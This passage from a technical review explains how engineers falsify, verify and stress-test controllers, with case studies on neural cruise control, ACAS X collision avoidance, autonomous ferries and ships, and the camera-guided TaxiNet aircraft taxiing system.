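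Breach, an established falsification tool, can run the search with an optimiser called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of random inputs, simulates each one and computes its robustness, then draws each new batch mostly from around the inputs with the lowest scores. Suppose one input scores +9 and another, in which the lead car brakes late, scores +3. The next batch will contain more late braking, and one of those runs may score −1. The search stops at the first negative score and returns that input as the counterexample. If no score is negative, it stops when it reaches its limit on runs or time.

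This procedure predates neural controllers and seems to work less well on them. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared falsification methods on conventional and neural versions of such models and concluded that existing methods were not effective enough for the neural ones. Xie and colleagues attributed this to optimisers getting stuck in local minima.

### A map of danger learned from runs

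Mosaic, a program by Xie and colleagues, guides its search with a rough map of where danger lies. It builds this map without an expert's help from 20,000 simulated runs with random inputs, in which it records the system's state, the controller's actions and the robustness.

It first compresses each state into three numbers, using a standard statistical method that keeps the combinations of variables that vary most. It then divides each number's range into ten intervals, giving a grid of up to 1,000 cells, and treats all states in a cell as the same state. It also rounds the controller's actions to whole numbers.

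The program then counts movements between cells. If the controller chose a certain action in a cell 200 times, and the system moved to a particular neighbouring cell 50 of those times, that move gets a probability of 0.25. The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Mosaic labels a cell dangerous if the lowest robustness recorded in it is below a threshold. If the states in a cell have very different robustness values, the program trains a classifier to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones.

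A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in such a model, can now answer questions about the future. Mosaic's question is whether the chance of reaching a dangerous cell within ten steps exceeds 80%. For example, suppose that from the current cell the system moves straight into danger with probability 0.6 and into a second cell with probability 0.3, and that the second cell leads to danger with probability 0.8. The chance of danger within two steps is

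$$0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.84$$

and the answer is yes.

Xie and colleagues use these answers in two ways. One is a monitor that checks the map every five seconds while the car is driving and hands control to the conventional controller if the answer is yes. They tested this on five neural cruise controllers. Three were trained by reinforcement learning, using the DDPG, SAC and TD3 algorithms, and the other two learned from examples of a conventional controller's behaviour. The table gives the share of time, averaged over 100 random runs, in which each car kept the safety distance *D*<sub>safe</sub> and met its speed target.

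| Controller | Safe distance, alone | Speed target, alone | Safe distance, with monitor | Speed target, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 97% | 65% | – | – |
| DDPG | 99% | 29% | 99% | 31% |
| SAC | 93% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| TD3 | 85% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Imitation, 3 layers of 50 neurons | 51% | 91% | 98% | 64% |
| Imitation, 4 layers of 30 neurons | 53% | 82% | 97% | 69% |

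The monitor helped most where the network was worst, largely by handing control to the conventional controller. On a Toyota model of fuel injection, however, the monitor reduced safety from 84% to 76% for one network and from 79% to 70% for another, because the conventional controller was worse than both networks. The five-second interval is also long for a car, which travels 100 metres in that time at 20 metres per second.

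The other use is falsification. Mosaic starts with a queue of random inputs and simulates the first. If the robustness is negative, it returns that input. Otherwise, it looks up where the run stood on the map after five seconds, and if danger is likely from there, the input joins the back of the queue. An optimiser then tries small changes to the input for a fixed number of rounds before Mosaic takes the next one from the queue. The optimiser improves promising inputs, and the queue keeps it from using the whole budget on one of them.

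The map can be wrong because two states in the same cell may need different actions, or because two slightly different accelerations may round to the same number. The model also doesn't record how the system arrived in a cell, which matters if something outside the three numbers, such as a delayed brake response, affects what happens next. Xie and colleagues checked the labels on 1,000 new random runs per controller. The labels were right for more than 99.9% of states in the fuel model and in a model of a chemical reactor, but for only 86% in cruise control, which has more state variables. Even the high figures describe the states that random inputs reach often. A failure that needs an unusual sequence of events may lie in a part of the grid that the 20,000 runs never entered.

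### What the searches found

Xie and colleagues compared Mosaic with Breach, with purely random inputs, and with a version of Mosaic that refills its queue at random instead of using the map. They had nine neural controllers across the three models and one or two rules for each, which made 16 problems, and gave every method 30 trials on each problem. For the cruise-control rule above, the methods found a counterexample in this many of the 30 trials:

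| Controller | Random inputs | Breach | Mosaic without the map | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| SAC | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| TD3 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Imitation, 3 layers of 50 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Imitation, 4 layers of 30 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |

Mosaic did best on 13 of the 16 problems, counting ties in favour of the method that needed fewer simulations. In this table, it keeps most of its advantage over Breach even without the map, which clearly helps for TD3 but makes results worse for DDPG. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the run times and simulation counts the preprint gives for them match those of other entries to the decimal.

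The comparison of simulation counts also needs a correction. Mosaic's successful searches on this rule took between 47 and 109 simulations on average, but that excludes the 20,000 runs used to build each map. Xie and colleagues appear to set the danger threshold at zero. If so, a cell counts as dangerous only when one of those random runs had already broken the rule there, so a tester who wanted just one counterexample could have stopped before building the map. The map makes more sense if a team reuses it, for the monitor or for many later searches.

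### Do neural controllers fail more?

These experiments do not show whether neural or conventional controllers perform better in general. In cruise control, the conventional controller kept the safety distance more of the time than four of the five networks, but in fuel injection it did worse than both networks. The cruise-control networks trained by imitation kept the safety distance barely half the time, so training a network to imitate a cautious controller does not guarantee that it will keep a safe distance.

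A search may find fewer failures in a neural controller because the controller is safer or because the search is poor, and the success rate alone can't distinguish the two. The table does contain evidence of poor search. Breach's optimiser found no failures in 30 trials against the shallower, three-layer imitation network, although random inputs broke the rule in five.

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, compared the designs of conventional and AI-enabled controllers. They sorted the blocks in 62 Simulink controllers, 31 of each type, into ten categories, and surveyed 13 practitioners about 12 of the models. The two groups were similar in structure. Ports, interfaces and subsystems made up 69% of the blocks in conventional controllers and 72% in AI-enabled ones, and the control law made up little of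 either.

The finding most relevant to safety is that blocks imposing limits, such as a cap on a signal or its rate of change, appeared in 32% of the conventional controllers but only 13% of the AI-enabled ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul argue that developers of learned controllers move such limits into training, for example as penalties in the reward, where a reviewer of the finished diagram can't see them. The practitioners still rated these blocks as slightly more essential in the AI-enabled models, perhaps because they mistook other signal-processing blocks for limits.

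The 13% figure is weaker evidence about neural control in general than it seems. Of the 31 AI-enabled models, 23 are reinforcement-learning controllers in the same standard wrapper, and none of these has a limiting block. Four of the other eight have one, a higher share than among the conventional controllers. Five of these eight use fuzzy logic, which need not involve a neural network. A model without a limiting block may also still have a limit, either inside the agent or in the machine.

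Yusuf and Gaaloul did not run the controllers, so their study does not show that neural versions fail more or are harder to falsify. It does suggest that reviewers often have to test a learned controller to find out what limits it stays within.

### When the search finds nothing

The main objection to falsification is that an unsuccessful search proves nothing, and Xie and colleagues' results illustrate this. They also tested a more lenient rule, which the car breaks only if it stays too close for five seconds. Any run that breaks this rule also breaks the strict one. Yet against the DDPG controller, Breach found violations of the lenient rule in 8 of 30 trials and of the strict rule in none. A tester who had run only the strict search might have concluded that the controller always kept a safe distance.

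Random testing at least allows a statistical statement. If the tester draws runs independently from a disturbance model and the true failure probability is 1%, the chance that 300 runs in a row all pass is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Three hundred clean runs are reasonable evidence that the failure probability is below 1%. Similar evidence for a probability below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. This calculation doesn't apply to an optimiser's runs, because each run depends on earlier results and the inputs don't follow a realistic distribution.

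Testers without a disturbance model can measure coverage, or how well their tests fill the space of possible inputs. Corso and colleagues describe two measures of coverage. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test. If the only input is a braking strength from 0 to 10 and the tester has tried 0, 2, 4, 5 and 10, the largest gap is between 5 and 10, and the dispersion is half its width, 2.5. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If half of the tests fall in a region that makes up a tenth of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.4.

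The size of the space is a problem for both measures. A grid with ten values for each of ten accelerations has ten billion points. Testers can measure coverage of the system's states instead, but many combinations of states may be impossible to reach, so coverage may never get close to 100%. One remedy is to stop testing when new runs hardly increase coverage.

Neuron coverage instead measures activity inside the network, as the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. It is analogous to the share of a program's lines that its tests have executed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily improve fault detection.

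The analogy with program code is weak. An untested line of code may contain a mistake that no other line reveals, whereas a network's behaviour comes from many neurons acting together. The imitation network with four layers of 30 has 120 hidden neurons. A few ordinary drives might activate all of them, but if each neuron can be on or off, there are up to 2^120 combinations, and a dangerous one may never have occurred. Neuron activation also doesn't measure closed-loop behaviour, where a failure can develop over several seconds of individually reasonable decisions. Zheng and colleagues propose measuring coverage by meaningful situations and known hazards, such as which interactions between vehicles the tests have included. Engineers would learn more from this measure, but they would again have to list the situations that matter.

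### Proof for small networks

Formal verification tries to cover the starting states between those tested. In reachability analysis, a program simulates a whole set of starting states at once. Suppose the gap is initially between 40 and 45 metres and the controlled car is closing it at between 0 and 2 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, ignoring acceleration, the gap must be between 39.8 and 45 metres. The program also bounds the accelerations the network could choose in those states and uses these limits to bound the next set of states. If none of the sets computed over the full run touches the forbidden region, no run from those starting states can fail.

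The guarantee usually covers only a fixed period and holds only for the equations in the model. Zheng and colleagues cite a successful case, an emergency-braking controller trained by reinforcement learning and verified together with a model of the car. The main difficulty is that each calculated set has to be somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess builds up over many steps. The calculated set may eventually touch the forbidden region even though the real car never would.

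Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, control this excess by dividing the starting states into pieces. They put a spacecraft's neural controller into its equations of motion and approximate the outcome with a polynomial in the starting state. For a polynomial of order *n* on a piece of size *r*, the error is at most

$$C\,r^{\,n+1}$$

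where *C* depends on how sharply the system's behaviour changes. With a fifth-order polynomial, halving a piece cuts this bound by a factor of at least 64. The method needs a smooth controller, and the more state variables there are, the more pieces it may need.

A different kind of proof removes the time limit. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a network that drives a car along a single highway lane by choosing to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. They used a theorem prover to show that the car can avoid hitting the one ahead for as long as it keeps this condition true:

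$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} + L < x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

The left side is where the controlled car would stop if it braked now, plus a car's length *L*, and the right side is where the car ahead would stop. Here *x* is a car's position, *v* its speed and *b* its braking strength. The proof assumes that the controlled car has weak brakes and the car ahead has strong ones. If both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, and the controlled car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the car ahead at 8, their positions must be more than 40 − 25 + 5 = 20 metres apart. To hold its speed or accelerate, the controlled car also needs room for the distance it covers until its next decision.

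A second program then checked all permitted inputs at once for any where the network chose an action that this proof did not allow. It found 14,917 regions of such inputs in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. In a separate test with a hard-braking car ahead, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Its training simulator had rarely included emergency braking, so the network had not learned to allow for it. When a monitor used the proved condition to override unsafe actions, none of the 1,000 runs ended in a crash.

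Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network with frequent emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions with unsafe actions, and simulations started in those regions again produced thousands of crashes. This is the clearest case for proof over sampling. The two results are compatible because the test runs show only that crashes were rare among the starting conditions the testers drew, while the verifier also checked all the others.

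Prebet and colleagues limited the second network to two layers of 16 neurons because the time needed to verify a network and list its counterexamples grows exponentially with its size. By comparison, the two imitation networks for cruise control had 150 and 120 hidden neurons. Zheng and colleagues point out that tools can now check some properties of realistic perception networks, but that these properties still have to be connected to the behavior of the whole car.

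Proof also depends on the model matching the simulator, and here the two did not match. According to the case study's written specification, "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15 when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks with direct control of acceleration before their proof applied. Later they found 221 simulated crashes in which the car hit the one ahead even though it braked as the proof required. A falsification tool would have reported each crash as a counterexample, but the cause was the simulator's coarse time steps, and the crashes disappeared when the team made the steps finer.

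## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

The falsification programs used on cruise control return the first failure they find, however unlikely it is. They are poorly suited to testing a mature safety system, because that failure may be one that no controller could prevent, such as a crash with a driver who swerves into the car's lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure instead. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to test the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full and reports what AST found in several prototypes.

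Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision avoidance system as a last safeguard. It tracks nearby aircraft and, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so they do not send both pilots the same way. The older system, TCAS, has a good record but would produce many more unnecessary alerts in busier skies. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as its successor in September 2018.

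ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of numbers rather than a neural network, so it is not a learned controller. Engineers computed the table in advance by optimising the trade-off between collisions and alerts in a probabilistic model of encounters. An engineer can read any entry, but the entries do not show how a series of them will play out over forty seconds with two pilots who react late. AST does not use the table. The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden, and the testers could have swapped in a neural network without changing their search. Other researchers have trained networks to imitate the table of a version for drones, because a network takes up less memory.

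### A reward that adds up to a likelihood

AST lets a reinforcement-learning program choose the disturbances. At each time step *t*, the program picks a disturbance *x*<sub>t</sub> as its action, the simulator moves on, and the program receives a reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \end{cases}$$

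Here *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability density of the disturbance in the current state, *R*<sub>E</sub> is a fixed bonus of zero or more, and *d* is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. The total reward of a failing run is

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + R_E = \log \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) + R_E$$

If the bonus is zero, this is the log-likelihood of the run. Any other bonus adds the same amount to every failing run's reward and leaves their order unchanged. So the failing run with the highest reward is the most likely failure.

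The miss distance guides the search before it has found a failure, much as robustness does in falsification. For ACAS X, a failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues defined the miss distance as the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so a safe run is penalized by at least 100 points if the distance is in feet. One of the failing runs they found has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is only about −40. Even a very unlikely failure therefore usually gets a higher reward than a run that narrowly avoids one.

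The log-densities also affect which kind of failure the search prefers. Suppose that the disturbance is a gust of wind with a Gaussian distribution, and that *z* is its strength in standard deviations. The log-density of a gust is

$$\log p = -\frac{z^2}{2} - 0.92$$

The 0.92 is the same at every step, so it doesn't affect comparisons between runs of equal length. For a steady wind of one standard deviation over five steps, the *z*²/2 terms add up to 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. For a single gust of three standard deviations in five otherwise calm steps, they add up to 9/2 = 4.5. If both cause a near collision, the search ranks the steady wind higher because it is about seven times as likely. In general, because *z* is squared, the search favours failures that build up from several ordinary events over those that need one extreme event.

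The constant does matter when runs have different lengths, which happens because a run stops as soon as it fails. The constant also depends on the unit of measurement. In a unit that makes the standard deviation 0.1 instead of 1, a calm step adds 1.38 to the score instead of subtracting 0.92, which raises the score of a late failure relative to an early one. Lee and colleagues describe their densities as an unnormalised measure of likelihood, so the figure of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is not the probability that the encounter will happen.

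### Searching with random seeds

Many simulators do not let testers set the disturbances or read the state. Lee and colleagues test such simulators by controlling only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. The search program sends the simulator a new seed for each simulated second. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, then reports the disturbance's probability density, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. Because the same seed always gives the same random numbers, the program can return to an earlier situation by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there.

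The program chooses the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs also use. It builds a tree in which each branch point stands for the list of seeds so far. In every run, it starts at the root and follows seeds that it has tried before. At each branch point, it picks the seed with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where *Q* is the average reward that followed this seed in earlier runs, *n* is the number of those runs, and *N* is the number of visits to the branch point. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few trials, and Lee and colleagues set *c* to 100. Suppose that, after 100 visits, one seed has an average of −300 over 20 runs and another has −320 over 2 runs. The bonuses are about 48 and 152, which gives scores of −252 and −168, so the program goes back to the seed it has tried only twice.

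The program also has to try new seeds, but if it used a new one on every visit, it would never learn which were good. It adds a seed only when the branch point has fewer than 0.5*N*<sup>0.85</sup> of them after *N* visits, or about 25 after 100 visits. When a run leaves the known part of the tree, the program adds a branch point there and finishes the run with random seeds. It then updates the averages along the path. At the end, it returns the seeds of the best run, which engineers can replay to watch the failure.

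Nearby seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated disturbances, so the program can't take a promising gust and make it slightly stronger, as the optimiser in Breach can. It can only draw from the disturbance model and build on the draws that turned out well.

### What the search found

In the ACAS X tests, every aircraft carried the system. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions and speeds from a statistical model of US air traffic, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data. The disturbances were the pilots' own changes of speed, climb rate and turn rate in each second, with probabilities from the same model. Nothing else was random. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed every advisory perfectly, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three.

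The program searched 100 of these encounters, with 2,000 runs of up to 50 seconds for each, and found a near collision in 18. It also searched 100 encounters in which three aircraft flew towards the same point, with 1,000 runs for each, and found a near collision in 25. These figures are not failure rates, because the starting positions made a conflict likely and the program then searched for ways to cause one. In a separate comparison using about six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was roughly 1 in 5,700 with a later version of ACAS X and 1 in 4,600 with TCAS.

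Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none. Random sampling works with millions of runs, and it then provides a probability, which AST cannot. Nobody knows whether a near collision was possible in the 82 encounters where the search found none.

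One failure shows how pilots' delayed reactions can make good advice harmful. ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft cross in altitude before the pilot reacts, so the climb starts from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reverses its advice, the pilot again reacts late, and the aircraft nearly collide 36 seconds into the encounter. Both aircraft also turn towards each other, which contributes to the failure by leaving less time.

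Other failures were less realistic. In some, the pilot first flew hard against the advice and then obeyed it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards one that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues say that these sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the traffic alert that real pilots receive before the first advisory. ACAS X could guard against them by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

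The most useful result came from the encounters with three aircraft. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each receives contradictory messages from the other two. All three pilots then get the same instruction, and the aircraft converge without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this design fault and were working on it, but the search found it without any hint of where to look, which is good evidence that the search works.

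### The new system against the old

Before replacing TCAS, the FAA also wanted to know whether ACAS X would fail in encounters that TCAS handles safely. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator, one with each system, and gave both the same seeds. The program's reward increases by the bonus *R*<sub>E</sub> if ACAS X fails and decreases by the same amount if TCAS fails. If ACAS X keeps the aircraft apart, the miss distance is subtracted from the reward, and if TCAS does so, the miss distance is added. The log-densities from both simulators still count toward the reward.

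The bonus has to be large for this to work. Suppose ACAS X fails in one encounter while TCAS keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart, and in another ACAS X keeps them 1,000 feet apart and TCAS 3,000. Without a bonus, and leaving out the log-densities, the rewards are 600 and 2,000, so the encounter in which nothing failed scores higher. A bonus of 10,000 raises the first reward to 10,600. However, the distance under TCAS still counts after ACAS X has failed. If it is in feet, an extra 100 feet outweighs an enormous difference in likelihood, so the best-scoring run need not be the most likely one. The comparison is also imperfect because the same seed can produce different manoeuvres in the two simulators once the two systems give different advice.

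Lee and colleagues added a heavy penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against the advice, because the ACAS X team knew about those failures and wanted to see others. They also kept the ten best runs from each search instead of one. Each search took three hours on a single processor, so the 2,700 encounters took 8,100 processor-hours. They later repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

| Search for | Encounters searched | Runs per encounter | Encounters with a near collision |
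|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Failure of ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Failure of ACAS X but not TCAS | 2,700 | 3,000 pairs | 10 |
| Failure of TCAS but not ACAS X | 2,700 | 3,000 pairs | 22 |

The 10 encounters produced 28 failing runs and the 22 produced 39. Lee and colleagues compare the numbers of runs and find the 39% difference reassuring, because other studies had also found ACAS X safer. Counting encounters is probably better, since several of the ten best runs from one search may be nearly the same. That comparison favours ACAS X more strongly, but the counts are small enough that the difference could be partly due to chance.

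Engineers can probably learn more from the individual failures than from the totals. In one, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X tells both pilots to level off, but the aircraft cross before they can do so. It then strengthens its advice in the same direction, which now brings the aircraft back together. TCAS gives no advice in this encounter, and the aircraft pass safely. In another, ACAS X warns too late to stop an aircraft that is turning and climbing fast, whereas TCAS warns earlier. ACAS X is designed to alert late, and it issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS in one set of about 293,000 simulated encounters. The developers have to decide whether fewer alerts are worth a few rare failures.

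TCAS has its own weakness in encounters where the aircraft are at almost the same altitude. In one such encounter, TCAS first gives advice just as the aircraft cross, so the pilots' delayed response brings them closer together. TCAS reverses the advice, the pilots respond late again, and the aircraft cross twice more before the near collision. ACAS X avoids this near collision by advising slightly earlier and keeping the same advice. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because it tracks the other aircraft's vertical speed better.

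### Does the method need a model of the system?

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) object that searching for the most likely failure requires a white-box model of the system as a Markov decision process. They argue that such a model is hard to write for a complex system and may behave differently from the real one.

The search with seeds does not use the simulator's equations. Lee and colleagues describe their problem as a Markov decision process, but the simulator serves as the model. They ran this search on a compiled program whose state they could not read. In their other version of adaptive stress testing (AST), the search reads the simulator's state but still needs no formula for how that state changes.

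A weaker form of the objection still holds. The simulator must behave identically whenever it receives the same seeds, and must report the density of each disturbance. If some component draws its own random numbers, replaying the seeds will not reproduce the same situation. The method of Norden and colleagues requires less of the simulator during the search. They choose the conditions of a run, such as the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and need only one number that measures how dangerous the run was. Both methods depend equally on a realistic disturbance model.

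### One failure or many

Norden and colleagues also distinguish between finding one bad situation and finding all the failures that are likely enough to matter. AST can be criticized on the second goal because, once it has found a failure, its reward favors finding a more likely run but not a different kind of failure.

The most likely single failure may also not be an example of the most likely kind of failure. Suppose a car can crash in one particular way with a probability of 0.001, and on a wet bend in 1,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 0.00001. AST would return the single crash, because no other run is as likely. But the crashes on wet bends have a combined probability of 0.01, ten times as high, and engineers should probably fix those first.

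The alternative is to sample from the whole distribution of failures, so that each kind turns up in proportion to its probability. Norden and colleagues do this with adaptive multilevel splitting. For example, a tester might start with 1,000 random runs and score each by its smallest gap. The program discards the 100 safest runs, whose gaps are above a certain limit, and replaces them with copies of the others. It then makes small random changes to the copies that are consistent with the disturbance model and keep each gap below the limit. It repeats this with lower and lower limits until all the runs are failures. Norden and colleagues then train a generative model on these runs. This is a neural network that produces new samples resembling its training data, so they can use it to draw further failures with little computation.

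This method can miss failures too. Small changes may not lead from one kind of failure to another, so the method may never find a kind that none of the early runs resembles. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and the way the program moves between them limit what it finds.

AST has partial remedies. Lee and colleagues found a variety of failures by starting from 100 different encounters, and sorted them into groups by hand. Keeping ten runs and penalising known failures also helped. These remedies may be enough for a developer who fixes one fault at a time and then searches again, but they do not measure how much risk remains.

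### Ferries and ships

Researchers have since applied stress testing to cars, drones and the camera images that guide a taxiing aircraft. They have also transferred failures found in simulators that need little computation to more detailed simulators. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel applied stress testing to the milliAmpere 2, a small driverless ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, in 2022. They tested an earlier version of its collision avoidance system, a conventional program that keeps the ferry on a fixed path and changes only its speed.

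The disturbances were the speed and heading of another vessel and the noise in the ferry's estimate of that vessel's position. Vatle and colleagues themselves chose the distributions and centred the other vessel's heading on its initial course. A failure occurred when the ferry entered a zone extending more than 20 metres from the other vessel's centre, which allowed for the size of both boats and a safety margin.

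At first, most failures were collisions in which the other vessel rammed the stationary ferry. Vatle and colleagues did not consider these the ferry's fault, so they changed the rule to count only collisions in which the ferry was moving. Many of the remaining collisions were still odd. In one, a boat heading almost due west turns south towards the ferry and hits it seven seconds later at 4.6 metres per second. The ferry's top speed is 1.2 metres per second, and its system updates the positions of other vessels only every four seconds. Vatle and colleagues admit that the realism of such collisions is debatable.

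Vatle and colleagues mainly asked how much a tester loses by treating the simulator as a black box. In the grey-box version, the search program reads the position and heading of every vessel and sets the disturbances directly. In the black-box version, it controls only the seeds. With 50,000 runs each, the grey-box search produced 4,493 failures (9.0% of runs) and the black-box search 4,035 (8.1%). They conclude that a tester who lacks detailed knowledge of the simulator can use the black-box version with little loss. This seems right for the number of failures, but many of the runs may repeat the same collision, and the totals do not show which version found the more likely failures.

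Ship simulators often combine parts from several companies, each of which hides the workings of its own part. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) tested a ship in such a simulator. The ship's simple collision avoidance system slows it and turns it to starboard, and can respond to only one other vessel at a time. The testers knew of this weakness and let the adversary control two other ships. To keep their courses plausible, the adversary sets up to five waypoints for each ship instead of steering it continuously, and no waypoint may turn the course by more than 30 degrees.

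Sitorus and colleagues wanted a reusable adversary, so they trained a neural network on 100 encounters instead of searching each one separately. They compared three learning algorithms, training a network five times with each. The table shows the share of the 100 encounters in which the network caused a collision with the ship under test.

| Learning algorithm | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Mean training time |
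|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO, which remembers earlier observations | 66.8% | 64% | 69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO, which uses only the current observation | 65.2% | 58% | 71% | 6.0 days |
| SAC, which also uses only the current observation | 51.8% | 43% | 57% | 7.1 days |

Sitorus and colleagues conclude that memory helps when the adversary can see only part of the simulator's state. The version of PPO with memory was more consistent, but the 1.6-point difference between the two versions is too small to support this conclusion, given how much results vary between training runs. SAC did worst overall, but it turned much more sharply in one encounter and caused a collision where the other two had failed. In some encounters a collision was physically impossible because the other ships were too slow or too far away. The networks were tested on the same 100 encounters they had trained on, so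 the scores do not show how well they would do in new traffic.

The collisions are not most-likely failures in the original sense either, because the total reward of a failing run is no longer its log-likelihood. The reward discourages sudden changes of course, using a bell-shaped curve that Sitorus and colleagues chose, but it also increases when the adversary heads towards the ship.

In a final experiment, Sitorus and colleagues made the ship turn to port instead of starboard. The trained adversary's success rate fell from 68% to 19%, but after it had trained on both versions of the ship, it caused collisions in 55% of encounters with either one. An engineer who used the original adversary as a fixed test would have wrongly concluded that the change had made the ship much safer.

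## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft: finding, explaining and repairing failures

TaxiNet is a prototype system that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. Boeing built it for a US military research project and did not intend to deploy it. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A short handwritten program turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Because TaxiNet's input is images, rather than the numerical positions used in the collision avoidance simulations, its testers have to vary how the runway looks as well as where the aircraft is. Several groups have since trained their own versions of the network, and it has become a common test case.

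In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) found failures in TaxiNet, explained them and retrained the network. Boeing gave the university members of the team a trained network without saying which images it had learned from, so they did not know in advance where it might be weak. They later received the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from that copy.

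### A runway written as a program

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Many of the tests started it further away than that, so the team relaxed the rule. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\square\,\left(|\text{CTE}| \le 1.5\right)$$

CTE is the cross-track error, the diamond means "at some moment in the first ten seconds", and the square means "from then on". An aircraft that keeps within the limit from an earlier moment also does so from the tenth second, so the usual definition of robustness simplifies to

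$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_{10 \le t \le 30} |\text{CTE}(t)|$$

The rule ignores the first ten seconds, so an aircraft that ran off the runway during that time and came back could still pass. The team also reported how often the aircraft left the runway.

The test scenes came from short programs in Scenic, a programming language for defining probability distributions over scenes. VerifAI, a testing toolkit, drew scenes from these programs, ran each one in a simulator, computed the run's robustness and added the result to a table. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the camera images and moved the aircraft.

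In each run, the Scenic program started the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. It also varied the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. It spread most of these values evenly over their ranges, but two thirds of the runs were dry, and rain fell only with suitable clouds. The team chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time. They had also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped this because its effect was negligible.

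Random sampling was enough to find failures. In just over 4,000 runs, or about 33 hours of simulated taxiing, the aircraft satisfied the rule in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. These rates apply to the runs generated by the Scenic program, not to taxiing at a real airport, where aircraft seldom start 8 metres from the centreline and angled 30 degrees away from it.

### From a table of runs to causes

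Each row of VerifAI's table holds the settings and robustness of one run. The toolkit can group failures automatically, but with so few parameters the team could plot robustness against each one.

TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning and passed almost every run in the late morning. It performed similarly from most starting positions along the runway, but when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres it veered off completely, with a robustness of around −30. The airport map showed that another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings. About 7.5% of the runs started in this stretch, so they may account for much of the 9.1% that left the runway.

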